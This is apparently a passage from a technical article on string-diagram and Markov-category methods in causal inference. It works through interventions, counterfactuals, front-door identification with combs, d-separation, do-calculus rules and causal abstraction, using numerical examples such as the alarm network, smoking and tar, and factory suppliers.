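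To find the effect of setting a variable to a particular value, one conditions on that value after the cut. Lorenz and Tull use string diagrams to show, for a model of smoking and lung cancer, that this gives the same result as forcing the variable to take the value. In the two-variable example, cutting A under A → B leaves the joint distribution unchanged because A was already a fair coin, and conditioning on A = 1 gives 0.8. Under B → A, cutting A gives all four outcomes probability 0.25, and conditioning on A = 1 gives 0.5.

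### Opening a variable

Opening a variable deletes its mechanism and leaves its wire as an input, which turns the model into an open model. If we open the alarm in the alarm network, the diagram becomes

```
  B       A     N       R
  |       |     |       |
  |       |    [n]     [r]
  |       |     |       |
  |       +--o--+       |
  |          |          |
 [b]         |         [e]
             |
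             A
```

The burglary and earthquake wires no longer run to the alarm. The diagram evaluates to a channel with one column for a ringing alarm and one for a silent alarm.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull call this an abstract Do-query, because it does not mention particular values, and write it Do(S), where S is the set of opened variables. Opening a variable adds an input to the diagram. They therefore do not count it as an intervention, since their interventions must leave a model's inputs unchanged. Opening is also not a functor from the syntax to itself, because a functor that fixes the wires must preserve a diagram's inputs and outputs.

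We can often simplify an opened diagram when only some of its outputs matter. Suppose we only want to know how the alarm affects the neighbour's phone call. Discarding the other outputs deletes the boxes for burglary, earthquake and radio. Only the neighbour's box remains, so its table gives the effect.

Yin and Zhang give a general recipe for the causal effect of a set of variables T on another set V. They take the variables in both sets and those on every directed path that ends in V and does not pass through or end in T. They then connect the mechanisms of these variables, with T as inputs. For a chain X → Y → Z, the effect of X on Z is the box for Y followed by the box for Z, or Σ_y P(z | y) · P(y | x). If Y is instead a common cause of X and Z, the recipe discards X and generates Z from a fresh value of Y.

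The resulting diagrams already belong to the free Markov category of the original graph, so the model's functor can evaluate them without a new model for each intervention.

### Setting a variable to a value

To force the variables in S to take values s, one opens them and plugs s into the open wires, which gives the concrete query Do(S=s). For the two-variable example, the operations give the following results.

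| | A → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|
| P(B=1) after observing A=1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(0,0), P(0,1), P(1,0), P(1,1) after cutting A | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.25 each |
| P(B=1) under Do(A), for inputs 0 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| P(B=1) under Do(A=1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The usual formula for interventions, known as truncated factorisation, follows from the diagram in three steps.

1. Each box contributes one factor to the joint distribution. Opening S deletes the boxes for the variables in S, so their factors disappear.
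2. A fixed value is deterministic, so copying it is the same as placing that value separately on every copy of the wire. Each remaining table therefore uses the columns in which the variables in S have the values s.
3. Any copy that runs to the top of the diagram outputs the fixed value with certainty, so every outcome with a different value has probability zero.

If every variable is an output, the result is

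P(v | do(S=s)) = ∏_{X not in S} P(x | values of the parents of X)

for outcomes v in which S has the values s, and 0 for all others.

For example, the alarm network originally gave probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.027 to the outcome with no burglary, a ringing alarm, a phone call and a radio report. If someone sets off the alarm on purpose, the factor of 0.3 disappears and the probability becomes 0.09. Conditioning on a ringing alarm instead divides 0.027 by the overall probability of an alarm, 0.145, which gives about 0.19.

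The second step requires a fixed value. If someone instead sets off the alarm with probability 0.7 and otherwise keeps it silent, the alarm and the phone call occur together with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Drawing the alarm's value separately for each copy of its wire would wrongly give 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245.

Yin and Zhang describe truncated factorisation as the defining axiom of a causal Bayesian network. On that approach, a network comes with a separate distribution for every intervention, and the axiom requires these distributions to satisfy the formula. In the diagrammatic approach, the formula follows from the definition of an edit. This derivation is not new evidence that the formula is true of the world, since the edit already assumes that the other mechanisms stay the same. Lorenz and Tull call this assumption the autonomy of mechanisms. It fails if, for instance, the neighbour stops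 responding to the alarm once she learns that someone is setting it off on purpose.

### Choosing between the three edits

Cutting is convenient for representing randomised experiments. It is also useful when every edited model should remain a Bayesian network on the same graph, with no inputs. Each value of the cut variable has positive probability after the cut, so one can condition on it even if it never occurs in the original model.

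Cutting requires a uniform distribution, which the whole numbers and the real line lack. Jacobs and colleagues leave variables with infinitely many values to future work.

On finite sets, the uniform distribution depends on how finely one divides the values. Cutting a variable that distinguishes non-smokers, light smokers and heavy smokers makes two thirds of people smokers, whereas cutting one that only distinguishes smokers from non-smokers makes half of them smokers. Cutting the detailed variable and then merging light and heavy smokers therefore gives a different result from merging them first and then cutting.

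Opening avoids both problems because it does not require choosing a distribution. In the earlier Gaussian example, where Y is X plus independent noise, observing Y = 2 moves the mean of X from 0 to 1, but opening Y and plugging in 2 leaves the mean of X at 0, since Y does not influence X.

Opening also requires fewer queries for claims about all values at once. For a fixed choice of outputs, a model with five yes-or-no variables has 2⁵ = 32 abstract Do-queries, one for each set of variables to open. It has 3⁵ = 243 concrete ones, because one can leave each variable alone, set it to "yes" or set it to "no".

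A concrete query is enough for a single prediction, and it is preferable when only some values make sense. For instance, a drug may come in only three doses. Interchange interventions on neural networks only allow values that the model produces on some input.

### Replacing one mechanism with another

Many real interventions do not force a variable to take a fixed value. Lorenz and Tull define an intervention as any replacement of mechanisms that gives a causal model on the same variables. The new mechanisms can have different parents from the old ones, as long as the resulting graph has no cycles. Their paper lists several special cases:

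- A **breaking** intervention replaces a mechanism with a distribution that ignores the variable's former causes. Do-interventions and cuts are examples.
- A **local** intervention keeps the mechanism but modifies its output. If a fault silences the alarm on half of the occasions when it should ring, the probabilities of ringing fall from 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0 to 0.475, 0.45, 0.15 and 0. The alarm still responds to burglaries and earthquakes.
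- A **wide local** intervention also makes the output depend on additional variables.
- A **rewiring** intervention exchanges the mechanisms of different variables, as when someone swaps the cables of two sensors.

Lorenz and Tull illustrate wide local interventions with a smoking policy that only affects young people. In their model, age influences a person's background, including education and socio-economic status, and background influences whether the person smokes. Under the policy, everyone aged 21 or under smokes with probability 0.1, while the old mechanism still applies to everyone else. If 30% of people with a certain background used to smoke, the rate falls to 10% among the young and stays at 30% among the rest. The policy adds an arrow from age to smoking in the graph. A do-intervention on smoking cannot represent this policy, because it would force everyone to behave the same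 way. The new mechanism also increases smoking among young people from backgrounds where fewer than 10% used to smoke, so a more careful model would need a different replacement mechanism.

One can make any such replacement in the diagram by opening the variable and connecting the new mechanism to the variable's wire. The new mechanism's inputs are copies of the wires for the variable's new parents. This only works if one can still arrange the boxes so that every wire runs upwards, which is the reason for the condition on cycles.

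Suppose burglars listen to the radio and loot when it reports an earthquake. The burglary box now takes the radio report as an input, and the diagram stays acyclic. But if burglars wait until the neighbour is on the phone, the call influences the burglary, which influences the alarm, which influences the call, so none of these three boxes can run first.

Whether a replacement is allowed can depend on the other replacements. If someone also fixes the alarm's state, the burglary no longer influences the alarm and the cycle disappears. Conversely, two replacements may each be allowed alone but create a cycle together. For example, the radio could report burglaries, or burglars could respond to the radio, but the model can't include both.

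### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen. Lorenz and Tull's example is whether Mary would have had a headache if she had taken an aspirin. If we know that she took no aspirin and had a headache, this question differs from asking how likely a headache is when people take aspirin, because we learn something about Mary from her headache.

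Answering the question requires a structural causal model. The diagram contains one copy of the model's deterministic functions for each scenario, or "world", and all copies share the same noise. One then intervenes in the hypothetical world and conditions on the facts in the actual one.

For a numerical example, let the noise be a fair ten-sided die. Without aspirin, Mary gets a headache on rolls 1 to 5. With aspirin, she gets one only on rolls 1 and 2. Assume that the decision to take aspirin is independent of the die. We can then treat the fact that she took none as a fixed input, which gives the diagram

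```
     H           H'
     |           |
    [f]         [f]
    | |         | |
    | +----o----+ |
    |      |      |
  [T=0]   [u]   [T=1]
```

In this diagram, u is the die roll, f is the function that determines whether she has a headache, and T is 1 if she takes aspirin. H is her actual headache and H′ is the hypothetical one. She had a headache, so the roll was between 1 and 5. With aspirin, she would still have had a headache on two of those five rolls, so the probability is 2/5 = 0.4, compared with only 0.2 for aspirin-takers in general.

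As in the food example, a different function can give the same table. Suppose instead that a headache with aspirin occurs on rolls 9 and 10. The joint probabilities for the two worlds are as follows.

| headache without aspirin | headache with aspirin | original function | changed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.2 |
| no | no | 0.5 | 0.3 |

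Both functions give a headache with probability 0.5 without aspirin and 0.2 with it, so they predict the same results for any randomised trial of aspirin. But under the changed function, aspirin would certainly have prevented Mary's headache. Other functions with the same table give a probability between 0 and 0.4 that she would still have had it, so the table determines only this range.

The copied noise wire is essential. If each world had its own die, the worlds would be independent and the answer would be 0.2 whatever had happened to Mary. Using the probability table as a box in each world would have the same effect.

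Determinism also helps simplify larger counterfactual diagrams. When two worlds apply the same function to copies of the same inputs, one can replace the two boxes with a single box and copy its output. Lorenz and Tull give an algorithm that simplifies counterfactual diagrams by rewriting them, and its results correspond to those of make-cg, an established graph-based algorithm. Their definition allows any number of worlds. They also discuss a generalisation in which worlds can differ by interventions other than do-interventions and the facts can be uncertain.

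### Comparison with Pearl's graph surgery

In Pearl's standard account, an intervention deletes the arrows into a variable and fixes its value, and truncated factorisation gives the new distribution. Editing a string diagram does the same thing, but changes the causal structure and the calculation together, because the remaining boxes are exactly the factors left in the truncated factorisation.

The main advantage is that one definition of an edit covers every target category. Yin and Zhang mention models that only specify which outcomes are possible. In such a model of the alarm network, the alarm cannot ring without a burglary or an earthquake. If we open the alarm and set it to ring, it can ring without either. The edit is the same as before, although the model contains no probabilities.

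String diagrams also treat a model's original inputs and its opened variables the same way. When burglary is already an input of the alarm network, opening the alarm makes it a second input. If we only want to know about the phone call and the radio report, the burglary wire ends in a discard, which shows that burglary has no effect on them once we control the alarm.

Lorenz and Tull argue, using worked examples, that diagrams make causal reasoning more intuitive and reduce bookkeeping. For finite models, however, the diagrams do not produce any new interventional quantities. Pearl's formula gives the same 0.8 and 0.5 for the two-variable example, and his method for counterfactuals, which updates the noise on the facts before intervening, gives the same 0.4 for Mary. Editing a diagram also does not supply missing probability tables. If the table for a hidden common cause is unknown, the edited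 diagram is still well defined, but evaluating it from observed data requires a further argument.

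## Computing an effect from observed data

An effect is identifiable if the diagram and the distribution of the observed variables together determine it, even when some of the tables involve an unrecorded variable. Jacobs and colleagues show how to calculate such an effect using an example from Pearl's textbook, in which a hidden factor may influence both smoking and cancer.

### Smoking, tar and cancer

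Let S be 1 for smokers, T be 1 for people with tar in their lungs, and C be 1 for people with cancer. The invented data are as follows.

| P(S, T, C) | C=0 | C=1 |
|---|---|---|
| S=0, T=0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| S=0, T=1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| S=1, T=0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| S=1, T=1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Adding up rows shows that 63% of people do not smoke and 37% do. Ignoring tar and disintegrating the joint distribution of S and C, which means splitting it into the marginal (0.63, 0.37) and a channel from S to C, gives

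| C given S, observed | S=0 | S=1 |
|---|---|---|
| C=0 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| C=1 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

Smokers have cancer about 3.5 times as often as non-smokers. Suppose nobody measured tar. One explanation is that smoking causes cancer exactly as this table describes, and the hidden factor H has no effect. In that case, 68% of people would get cancer if everyone smoked. Another explanation is that H completely determines who smokes, and that cancer depends only on H. Then 37% of people would get cancer whether everyone smoked or nobody did. Both explanations give the same joint distribution of S and C, so we can't tell which is correct from data on these two variables alone.

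Measuring tar helps if one also accepts the following diagram.

```
  S      T      C
  |      |      |
  |      |     [c]
  |      |     | |
  |      +--o--+ |
  |         |    |
  |        [t]   |
  |         |    |
  +----o----+    |
       |         |
      [s]        |
       |         |
       +----o----+
            |
           [h]
```

Two missing wires represent the important assumptions. No wire runs from S to the cancer box, so smoking affects cancer only through tar. No wire runs from H to the tar box, so the hidden factor affects tar only through smoking.

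### The calculation

The tables for h, s and c are unknown, but the box t does not involve H. One can therefore compute the table for t from the data and divide the joint distribution by it.

1. **Compute the tar channel.** For example, 0.22 of all people smoke and have tar, and 0.22 / 0.37 ≈ 0.59.

| g = P(T given S) | S=0 | S=1 |
|---|---|---|
| T=0 | 0.952 | 0.405 |
| T=1 | 0.048 | 0.595 |

2. **Divide each joint probability by the matching entry of g.** The result is a channel f from T to pairs (S, C), which contains the combined contribution of h, s and c. For instance, its last entry is 0.2 / 0.595 ≈ 0.336.

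| f | T=0 | T=1 |
|---|---|---|
| S=0, C=0 | 0.525 | 0.210 |
| S=0, C=1 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| S=1, C=0 | 0.247 | 0.034 |
| S=1, C=1 | 0.123 | 0.336 |

3. **Discard the S output of f.** This adds the rows that share a value of C, and leaves the effect of tar on cancer.

| k = P(C given do(T)) | T=0 | T=1 |
|---|---|---|
| C=0 | 0.772 | 0.244 |
| C=1 | 0.228 | 0.756 |

4. **Cut S, so that a fair coin decides who smokes.** The coin's result goes into g, and the output of g goes into k. Each new joint probability is ½ · g(t | s) · k(c | t).

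| P(S, T, C) after the cut | C=0 | C=1 |
|---|---|---|
| S=0, T=0 | 0.367 | 0.109 |
| S=0, T=1 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| S=1, T=0 | 0.156 | 0.046 |
| S=1, T=1 | 0.072 | 0.225 |

5. **Disintegrate the new distribution over S and C.** The marginal for S is (0.5, 0.5), and the channel is

| C given S, after the cut | S=0 | S=1 |
|---|---|---|
| C=0 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| C=1 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Jacobs and colleagues print 0.38 for the first entry of the distribution after the cut, but their data give 0.37 to two decimal places. The final cancer rates computed here agree with theirs. In a randomised trial, smokers would get cancer about twice as often as non-smokers, so smoking has a considerable effect, but a smaller one than the raw data suggest.

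The last channel is the matrix product k ∘ g, so it does not depend on using a fair coin. Opening S gives the same channel without choosing a distribution. Written out, it is the front-door formula of standard causal inference:

P(c | do(s)) = Σ_t P(t | s) · Σ_s′ P(s′) · P(c | s′, t).

The direction of the effect depends on the details of the data. With joint probabilities 0.481, 0.119, 0.029, 0.001, 0.03, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.13, in the same order as before, the observed cancer rates are still 19% for non-smokers and 68% for smokers, but the formula gives 41% without smoking and 31% with it. In these data, tar is associated with less cancer among both smokers and non-smokers.

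The result also depends on the diagram, which data on S, T and C can't refute. Every joint distribution of the three variables fits it, since H could always be an exact copy of S. The same numbers also fit a diagram with no hidden factor and a direct wire from smoking to cancer. In that diagram, the observed rates of 19% and 68% are already the effects of smoking.

### Combs

The channel f is an example of a comb, a channel with a gap into which another channel fits. Removing the tar box from the diagram leaves

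```
  S        C
  |        |
  |       [c]
  |       | |
  |       T |
  |         |
 [s]        |
  |         |
  +----o----+
       |
      [h]
```

The comb outputs S, takes in T, then outputs C. Any channel from S to T fits into the gap, and inserting the original tar channel g gives back the observed distribution.

Some channels from T to pairs (S, C) do not allow this. Suppose a channel outputs S as an exact copy of its input T. If we connect it to a channel from S to T that swaps 0 and 1, then T must both equal S and differ from it, so no outcome is possible and the "probabilities" add up to 0. If the second channel instead copies S to T, both 0 and 1 are consistent and the total is 2.

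A comb avoids such loops because its early output cannot depend on its late input. A channel from (A₁, A₂) to (B₁, B₂) is a 2-comb if discarding B₂ leaves a channel from A₁ to B₁ next to a discard on A₂. In the smoking example, A₁ is empty, B₁ is S, A₂ is T and B₂ is C. Discarding C from f gives P(S=0) = 0.63 in both columns, as the definition requires.

Connecting an output back to an earlier input requires a wire that bends downwards, and FStoch has no such wires. Jacobs and colleagues therefore make this connection in the larger category of matrices with non-negative entries. The comb condition ensures that the result is again a stochastic matrix.

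Their factorisation theorem covers any joint distribution of three variables A, B and C with full support, meaning that every combination of values has positive probability. There is exactly one channel g from A to B and one comb f from B to (A, C) such that

P(a, b, c) = g(b | a) · f(a, c | b).

For existence, one can take g(b | a) = P(b | a) and f(a, c | b) = P(a) · P(c | a, b), since their product is the joint distribution by the chain rule. For uniqueness, discarding C and applying the comb condition gives P(a, b) = g(b | a) · P(a), which determines g. No entry of g is zero, so dividing the joint distribution by g determines f. If A has only one value, the theorem reduces to ordinary disintegration.

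The theorem applies to every full-support distribution, whatever caused it, so we need the diagram to know that g and f are the contributions of particular mechanisms. If the diagram had a direct wire from smoking to cancer, the same matrix f would exist, but replacing the smoking mechanism would also change how f produces cancer.

Zeros in g make the effect ambiguous. Suppose no non-smoker has tar, and the probabilities for non-smokers are 0.51 without cancer and 0.12 with it, while those for smokers stay the same. The data then can't determine the probability q that a non-smoker would get cancer if they had tar. Forcing everyone to smoke gives a cancer rate of about 0.30 + 0.37q, which could be anywhere from 30% to 67%. A zero in the cancer column alone causes no ambiguity, because the calculation never divides by it.

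### Which diagrams have the right shape

Jacobs and colleagues generalise the example to cutting a single variable X in a diagram of any size. The effect on the other observed variables is computable if one can divide the rest of the diagram into early, middle and late parts, with every box that takes X as an input in the middle part. Only observed variables may carry information from the early part to the middle part. One can then isolate the middle part by comb factorisation and reconnect it after the cut. The theorem does not state the condition of full support, but its proof needs that condition for comb factorisation.

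The result includes single-variable versions of two standard criteria, the front-door criterion and the back-door criterion. The effect of smoking illustrates the front-door criterion. The back-door criterion applies when observed variables block every non-causal connection between a cause and its outcome. The effect of tar on cancer meets this condition because the hidden factor reaches tar only through smoking. Among people with tar, 88% have cancer, but step 3 above gives 76% if everyone had tar. These figures differ because people with tar are mostly smokers, who tend to have the hidden factor.

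Jin Tian and Judea Pearl had already found a condition of this kind. They considered semi-Markovian models, in which each hidden variable has no causes and influences exactly two observed variables. A confounding path is a chain of observed variables in which each neighbouring pair shares a hidden cause. The joint effect of X on all other observed variables is identifiable exactly when no confounding path connects X to one of its children. Smoking meets this condition because its only child is tar, which shares no hidden cause with any other observed variable.

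A confounding path can have several steps. Suppose X influences Y, one hidden factor influences X and W, and another influences W and Y. The hidden factors connect X to Y through W, so the joint effect of X on W and Y is not identifiable. The effect on Y alone is identifiable, because discarding W breaks the path and leaves P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

The condition of Jacobs and colleagues is equivalent to Tian and Pearl's for semi-Markovian models, but is slightly more general because it allows other patterns of hidden variables. Unlike Tian and Pearl, they prove only that their condition is sufficient, and they leave necessity and interventions on several variables to future work.

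### Reading independence from a diagram

Observed data can sometimes refute a diagram, because a diagram implies that certain variables are independent. Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, study the disconnection test from the alarm example in detail. In this test, one discards every output except X, Y and Z, then removes the Z wire. Z separates X from Y if no path of wires and boxes, followed in any direction, still connects X to Y.

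In a chain from smoking to tar to cancer with no hidden factor, removing the T wire disconnects S from C. The diagram therefore implies that smoking gives no further information about cancer once we know about tar. But in the example, 67% of non-smokers with tar have cancer, compared with 91% of smokers with tar, which rules out the simple chain. Adding a hidden factor H keeps S and C connected through the boxes s and c when the T wire is removed, so the diagram no longer implies this independence.

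A collider is a variable with two causes, such as the choice C in the food model. Its causes, liking and nutrition, are disconnected when nobody observes the choice. If we condition on the choice, we remove only the output wire of its box. Both input wires stay attached, so liking and nutrition remain connected. The same happens if we condition on a receipt that records the choice, because the box for C must stay to supply the receipt's input.

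Fritz and Klingler's test for d-separation doesn't need the classical definition's separate clause for colliders and their descendants. They prove that the two definitions agree on every diagram that comes from a directed acyclic graph with all variables observed. Another established method first converts the graph to an undirected one by joining the parents of each variable. Fritz and Klingler's test doesn't need this step because a box already joins its inputs.

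Two separate claims connect the test to probability distributions, and they need different assumptions.

| claim | what it requires |
|---|---|
| If a channel fits the diagram, every separation in the diagram is a conditional independence in the channel. | The target category has conditionals. Hidden variables and repeated boxes are allowed. |
| If a channel has all the independences that the diagram implies, it fits the diagram. | Every wire is observed and every box appears only once. The target need not have conditionals in general. |

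For diagrams with inputs, the first claim also requires that all inputs be among the variables Y and Z. The second claim needs no general assumption about conditionals because the independences imply that the necessary ones exist. In finite sets, Gaussian maps and standard Borel spaces, both claims hold under the stated restrictions on the diagram. In general measurable spaces, where some conditionals don't exist, Fritz and Klingler prove only the second.

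The second claim can fail when a diagram repeats a box or contains hidden variables. A diagram that uses the same box for two coin tosses does not fit two independent coins with biases of 0.9 and 0.5, but the test cannot detect this because it only checks that the outcomes are independent, which is true in both cases. Fritz and Klingler leave open how to extend the claim to repeated boxes. Hidden variables can impose constraints other than independence. In experiments on Bell's theorem, some conceivable correlations satisfy every independence in the diagram, yet no classical hidden cause can explain them.

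The test also applies when nothing is random. For functions, "X is independent of everything else given Z" means X is a function of Z alone. Suppose a diagram has inputs A and C, where C determines an internal value Z, and A and Z determine an output X. A function fits this diagram if Z depends only on C, and X only on A and Z.

### A do-calculus for every Markov category

The do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, is a set of three rules for changing one expression about interventions into another. Yin and Zhang derive simpler versions of these rules in the free Markov category of a graph. In the table below, X, Y and Z are disjoint sets of variables, and a common-cause path consists of two directed paths that start at the same variable, one leading to Y and the other to Z.

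| rule | condition on the graph | conclusion for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X blocks every directed path between Y and Z and every common-cause path | P(y, z given do(x)) = P(y given do(x)) · P(z given do(x)) |
| 2 | X blocks every directed path from Y to Z and every common-cause path | P(y, z given do(x)) = P(z given do(x)) · P(y given do(x), do(z)) |
| 3 | X blocks every directed path from Z to Y | P(y given do(x), do(z)) = P(y given do(x)) |

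Each rule's conclusion is an equation between diagrams in the free category, and Yin and Zhang prove that it holds there exactly when the rule's condition does. Functors preserve these equations, so all three rules are valid in every Markov category, including those without conditionals. In some models, a conclusion can hold even when its condition fails. For example, the conclusion of rule 2 always holds when all mechanisms are deterministic functions, even if a common cause connects Y and Z.

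Pearl's own rules are more general because they also allow conditioning on observed variables. His second rule, for instance, states when

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w).

Such expressions have no direct counterpart in the free category, which usually lacks conditionals. In FStoch, one can divide instead. If all the probabilities are positive, dividing both sides of rule 2 by P(z | do(x)) gives the equation above with w omitted.

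In the smoking example, Rule 2 gives P(t | do(s)) = P(t | s), because no common cause or reverse path connects smoking and tar. Rules 2 and 3 together give P(c | do(s), t) = P(c | do(t)), so only the effect of tar on cancer remains to be found. Pearl's second rule gives P(c | do(t), s) = P(c | t, s) in one step, because observing S blocks the path from tar through smoking and H to cancer. The simpler rules cannot replace S by do(S) here, because forcing tar to be present gives a cancer rate of 91% among smokers, whereas forcing everyone to smoke and have tar gives 76%.

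Yin and Zhang nevertheless prove that the simpler rules are as strong as Pearl's when combined with the ordinary rules of probability. Their argument for a variable V, assuming all probabilities are positive, is as follows.

1. By rule 2, setting V's parents has the same effect on V as observing them. The same holds for all of V's non-descendants together.
2. By rule 3, setting all the non-descendants has the same effect on V as setting only the parents, because every directed path to V goes through a parent.
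3. Therefore P(v | non-descendants) = P(v | parents), and the joint distribution factorises along the graph.
4. The same argument works after an intervention, which gives truncated factorisation. Pearl's full rules follow from truncated factorisation and the rules of probability.

Rule 1 of the do-calculus follows from rules 2 and 3, so Yin and Zhang regard rules 2 and 3 as its causal core. The rest of the calculus comes from probability theory and may not be available in another target category.

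### Complete identification

None of these results makes more effects identifiable in finite probabilistic models. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, and independently Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, proved in 2006 that Pearl's do-calculus is complete. If the graph and the observed distribution determine an effect, the three rules and ordinary probability are enough to derive a formula for it.

The ID algorithm finds such a formula or reports that none exists. It divides the observed variables into confounded components, which are the groups connected by confounding paths. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) gives a short version of the test. To find the effect of smoking on cancer, it first removes S and keeps the variables that can still influence C, which are T and C itself. These no longer share a hidden cause, so the algorithm treats them separately. For C, it proceeds as follows:

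1. Start with all the variables, S, T and C. All of them are C or causes of C.
2. Keep only the confounded component that contains C, which is {S, C}.
3. Among these two variables, S no longer influences C, because its only route was through T. Remove S.
4. Only C remains, so its contribution is identifiable.

For T, the algorithm immediately reaches the component {T}. The contributions of {T} and {S, C} are g and f. Comb factorisation is a diagrammatic version of this established method, which Tian and Pearl call c-factorisation. With a direct wire from smoking to cancer, S would still influence C in the third step, so the algorithm could not shrink the set and would report failure.

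When the algorithm fails, the graph contains a structure called a hedge. *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (2018) explains that two models then exist with the same observed distribution but different effects. The two explanations of the smoking data without tar are such a pair. Shpitser and Pearl also gave a complete algorithm for effects within a subgroup, P(y | do(x), z). *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes one implementation of the basic algorithm. Someone who only needs a formula for a finite model can use existing tools without any category theory.

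Cakiqi and Little (2025), in *Algorithmic syntactic causal identification*, extend the categorical approach from single interventions to the full algorithm by translating a version of it into symmetric monoidal categories. Their version builds on an operation called fixing, which *A General Identification Algorithm For Data Fusion Problems Under Systematic Selection* (2024) describes as removing a random variable by treating it as fixed. In the smoking example, fixing T divides the joint distribution by P(t | s) and leaves f. Fixing S then leaves k. The order matters because one cannot fix a variable while it still influences another member of its confounded component.

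Cakiqi and Little perform these steps on the diagram's syntax before choosing an interpretation, and derive versions of the back-door and front-door formulas this way. They want to cover systems that do not use probabilities, such as relational databases, hardware description languages and distributed systems. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) applies the ID algorithm to probabilistic programs, which describe random processes. It replaces each "intervene" command with a program that estimates the intervention's effect from observations.

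The classical proofs of completeness do not automatically carry over to these settings. To show that an effect is not identifiable, they construct two probabilistic models in which the effect differs. Another target category may not contain such a pair, in which case an effect that the algorithm rejects could still be determined there.

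## Stating that one stochastic model abstracts another

Two causal models can describe the same system at different levels of detail. For example, a detailed model of a factory might record which supplier made each component, while a simpler one records only whether the supplier was domestic or foreign. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull define when a high-level model is an abstraction of a low-level one. Applying their definition takes four steps.

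1. **Choose the queries.** A query is a question that a model answers with a channel, such as Do(X) with output Y.
2. **Choose an alignment.** For each high-level variable X, pick a list π(X) of low-level variables and a function τ that turns their joint values into a value of X. The function must be surjective, meaning that every value of X comes from at least one low-level value. Some low-level variables may have no counterpart.
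3. **Pair the queries.** Match each high-level query with at least one low-level query that has the corresponding inputs and outputs.
4. **Check the consistency equation for each pair.** If the high-level query Q_H goes from X to Y and Q_L is its low-level partner, the equation is

τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X.

As a diagram, it reads

```
     Y            Y
     |            |
   [tau]        [Q_H]
     |            |
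   [Q_L]    =   [tau]
     |            |
   pi(X)        pi(X)
```

On the left, the low-level model computes a response to the query and τ translates the output. On the right, τ translates the input and the high-level model computes the response. The two sides must be the same probability table, although individual components can still turn out differently by chance.

### Merging two suppliers

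Let X be the supplier of a component, with three possible values, and let Y be 1 if the component fails within a year. Suppliers 1 and 2 are domestic and supplier 3 is foreign. The high-level variable X′ has only the values domestic and foreign, so τ merges suppliers 1 and 2 and leaves Y unchanged. The low-level model gives the following answer to Do(X).

| Q_L | supplier 1 | supplier 2 | supplier 3 |
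|---|---|---|---|
| Y=0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Y=1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A high-level table with failure rates of 0.2 for domestic and 0.7 for foreign suppliers satisfies the consistency equation, because

```
  Q_H            tau_X             Q_L

[0.8  0.3]     [1  1  0]     [0.8  0.8  0.3]
[0.2  0.7]  x  [0  0  1]  =  [0.2  0.2  0.7]
```

If the failure rate of supplier 2 changes to 0.3, no high-level table works. Multiplying any high-level table by τ_X duplicates its "domestic" column, so the first two columns of the product are equal. But the first two columns of the low-level table now contain different failure rates, 0.2 and 0.3.

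As with the light and heavy smokers, an average is valid only for a fixed mix. Suppose the factory's contract Z determines how much it buys from each supplier, and a manager can intervene to replace the contract.

| | old contract | new contract |
|---|---|---|
| share from supplier 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| share from supplier 2 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| share from supplier 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| total domestic share | 0.80 | 0.80 |
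| failure rate of domestic components | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| failure rate of all components | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Under the old contract, suppliers 1 and 2 have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 among domestic components, so the merged failure rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21. The new contract reverses the weights and raises the merged rate to 0.29. But a high-level chain from Z to X′ to Y predicts no change, because the domestic share is 80% under both contracts.

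Adding an arrow from Z to Y in the high-level model would let the domestic failure rate be 0.21 under the old contract and 0.29 under the new one, so the model would answer queries about Do(Z) correctly. But if someone bought a component from supplier 2 under the old contract, the model would still give a failure rate of 0.21, when the true rate is 0.3. The arrow would also suggest that the contract affects components other than through the choice of supplier.

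For finite sets, a high-level answer exists exactly when τ_Y ∘ Q_L has equal columns for any two inputs that τ_X merges. If it exists, it is unique because τ_X is surjective, so every high-level column must match the column of at least one low-level input.

The columns need to be equal only after τ_Y has translated the output. Suppose failures can be minor or major. Supplier 1 has minor failures with probability 0.15 and major ones with probability 0.05, and supplier 2 has the reverse. Merging the suppliers is impossible if Y records how serious a failure is. If the high-level model also merges minor and major failures, both suppliers have a failure rate of 0.2 and the equation holds.

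### The equation as naturality

The high-level queries generate a category whose diagrams contain one box per query. There are two ways to interpret these diagrams as channels:

- The high-level model's functor, written ⟦−⟧_H, sends each query Q to the high-level answer.
- The functor π first sends Q to its low-level partner π(Q). The low-level model's functor ⟦−⟧_L then sends π(Q) to the low-level answer.

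For the alignment's maps to form a natural transformation, each query Q from X to Y must satisfy

τ_Y ∘ ⟦π(Q)⟧_L = ⟦Q⟧_H ∘ τ_X.

This is the consistency equation, with π(Q) as Q_L and the two models' answers written out.

It is enough to check one equation per query, because the equations for larger diagrams follow. If a query R takes the output of Q as its input, τ slides past R_L and then past Q_L:

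τ_Z ∘ R_L ∘ Q_L = R_H ∘ τ_Y ∘ Q_L = R_H ∘ Q_H ∘ τ_X.

For queries side by side, τ slides past each one separately.

Larger diagrams can also contain copies, and only functions commute with copying. This is why an alignment cannot use random channels.

### Downward and upward abstractions

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two kinds of abstraction by the direction of the map between queries. A **downward abstraction** sends each high-level query to one low-level query. It consists of a functor π and a natural transformation τ with surjective components. In the supplier example, π sends Do(X′) to Do(X).

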